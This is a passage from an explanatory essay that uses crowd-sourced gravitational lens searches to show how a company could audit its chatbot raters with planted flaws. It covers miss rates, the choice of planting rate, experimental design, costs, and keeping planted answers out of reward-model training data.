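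*Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared calibrating volunteers individually with calibrating them as a crowd. The 769 volunteers sorted candidates into definite, probable, possible and non-lenses, and the researchers treated professional astronomers' consensus as the correct answer. The individual calibration used a median of only 13 known-answer judgments per volunteer. The crowd calibration treated all the volunteers as one person and used 2,000 judgments, 500 for each grade.

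The crowd-level record worked well for obvious non-lenses, which reached a probability of 85% after four judgments. Going beyond 500 judgments per grade brought little improvement. For definite lenses, using individual records led to a confident answer much faster. But every known-answer image a volunteer grades takes the place of a new one, so improving individual records means grading fewer candidates. Thirteen judgments were evidently enough to improve the combined answer, though they would be far too few to decide whether to retrain someone.

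### Simulated lenses and real ones

The first search area contained 59 already known lenses. *New Gravitational Lens Candidates from the CFHTLS Discovered through Citizen Science* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) reports that 39 of them (66%) passed the first stage, compared with 94% of simulated lenses. The Wilson interval for the 66% runs from 53% to 77%, so chance does not explain the gap. A manager who relied on the simulations would have expected the crowd to miss 6% of real lenses, but it missed 34% of the known ones.

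Difficulty can explain the gap between the simulated and known lenses. The organisers had discarded simulated lenses that were likely to be hard to spot, but many of the known lenses came from software that subtracts the light of the foreground galaxy and so finds faint, compact lenses that were barely visible in the volunteers' images. Volunteers missed about 45% of the confirmed lenses from that software and about 20% of those from a program that looks for larger arcs. The overall frequency of lenses cannot explain the gap, because volunteers saw simulated and known lenses in the same stream without knowing which was which. However, they may also have missed some types of lens because those types were rare among the simulations.

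Sonnenfeld and colleagues deliberately included hard simulated lenses, some impossible to see, and gave volunteers images with the foreground light removed. The crowd found 90% of the easy simulated lenses but only a third of the hard ones. About 60% were easy, so it found roughly two thirds overall. Yet it found 49 of the 52 real lenses mixed in as known-answer images. This time the volunteers looked worse on the simulations than on the real lenses. Most of the real ones were probably fairly clear, because earlier searches had already found them.

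Both gaps are larger than any bias in the forty-rater audit. A company could choose the best planting rate and still be off by 28 points because its planted flaws were too easy to spot.

The newest search deals with this by using two methods. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, inserted simulated lenses at each stage of inspection to learn which kinds were lost, and found that they were mostly faint. To estimate how many real lenses the search had lost, they used random samples. Volunteers inspected 50,000 randomly chosen objects regardless of the software's scores, and experts graded about 3,000 objects regardless of the volunteers' judgments. The researchers estimate that the main search found 73% of definite lenses, with a range of 58% to 81%, but only 34% of definite and probable lenses together. These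 figures reflect losses from the software and its cut-offs as well as from the volunteers, so they don't measure how often people alone miss lenses.

The company with forty raters could use the same kind of random sample. Suppose its raters also wrongly mark down 7% of sound answers. Then about three in every 1,000 answers they pass contain a missed flaw. If experts re-checked 5,000 passed answers, they would find about 16 missed flaws. If the planted flaws had been as easy to spot as the first simulated lenses and had suggested a miss rate of 6%, the company would have expected the experts to find three. Even a re-check too small to measure the miss rate precisely can reveal an error that large.

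### Giving raters different rates

With constant planting, bursts or falling rates, the company can't tell how much the planting itself changed the result. It could find out by randomly assigning 20 raters to a 1% planting rate and the other 20 to a 10% rate, drawing from the same set of flaws for both groups.

Under the assumed curve, the two groups would miss 27.3% and 20.2% of planted flaws. But if raters' true miss rates have a standard deviation of ten points, the seven-point difference has a standard error of 4.5 points, and the company would have only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result.

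The company would do better to give every rater both rates, one month each, with half of the raters starting at 1% and half at 10%. Comparing each rater with themselves removes the differences between people. If planting affects all raters about equally, the standard error falls to 2.3 points and the chance of detecting the effect rises to nearly 90%. Raters may carry habits from the first month into the second, so the company should ignore the first few days after the switch.

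The two results also allow a correction. On the log-odds scale, the step from the 1% group's apparent prevalence (2.0%) down to the natural 1% is 0.39 times the step between the two groups. The estimate for unplanted work is therefore

27.3 + 0.39 × (27.3 − 20.2) = 30.0

This corrected figure has a standard error of about three points for the 40 raters. Planting at a constant 0.5% for the same two months would give a combined error of about 2.8 points, so the correction does not improve accuracy if the assumed curve is right. With the correction, though, the company no longer has to assume how strong the effect is. It still has to assume a straight line, but only over the short distance from 2.0% to 1%.

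Ordinary answers provide a further check, at no extra cost. The share of them that a rater flags is

f = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)F

where F is the false alarm rate. When only 1% of ordinary answers are flawed, correct catches contribute at most one percentage point, and nearly every flag is a false alarm. If planting at 10% lowered the raters' criterion enough to cut misses from 30% to 20.2%, the bell-curve model implies that false alarms would rise from 7% to about 12%. The share of ordinary answers flagged would go from 7.6% to 12.9%. A change that size would stand out even in one rater's month of work.

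The company would need a comparison group, because raters also flag more answers when the chatbot gets worse. The check also reduces the need for known-answer items without flaws, though such items remain useful where flaws are common or the company has little idea how common flaws are.

### What the planting costs

Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to write a flaw and have a colleague confirm it, a rater spends three minutes on each answer, and four raters see each one. The whole pool then works 2,000 hours in the month.

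| Planting rate | Different flaws needed | Expert hours | Rater hours on planted flaws | Rater hours with as many sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| 2% | 200 | 67 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 333 | 200 | 400 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |

Raising the planting rate from 2% to 10% takes 427 more hours of work, not counting any sound items. Under the assumed curve, the increase leaves the error for one rater almost unchanged and doubles the error for the pool. If planting had no effect on the raters, the same hours would cut both errors by more than half. At a 30% planting rate, with a sound item for each planted flaw, the raters would spend 60% of their time on tests.

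The altered ratings may be a bigger problem than the hours the audit takes. While planting flaws at a 10% rate, the company would still collect 36,000 ordinary ratings for training. With a miss rate of 20.2% and a false alarm rate of 12%, its raters would catch about 35 more natural flaws than usual but also mark down about 1,800 more sound answers.

Planted answers must also stay out of the training data. At 10%, raters would pass about 810 planted flaws as sound, compared with 73 natural ones. If the company forgot to remove them, the reward model would be trained on eleven approved planted flaws for every natural one, and the chatbot would learn from flaws the auditor had introduced. Where raters compare two answers, the company has to delete the whole comparison, since the sound answer may have won only because the other one had a planted flaw. Sonnenfeld and colleagues took a similar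 precaution before their search began, removing the roughly 4,000 galaxies they used as known non-lenses from the sample volunteers would search. A company can keep its list of planted answers outside the rating tool, so that raters cannot see it, and check every export against it.
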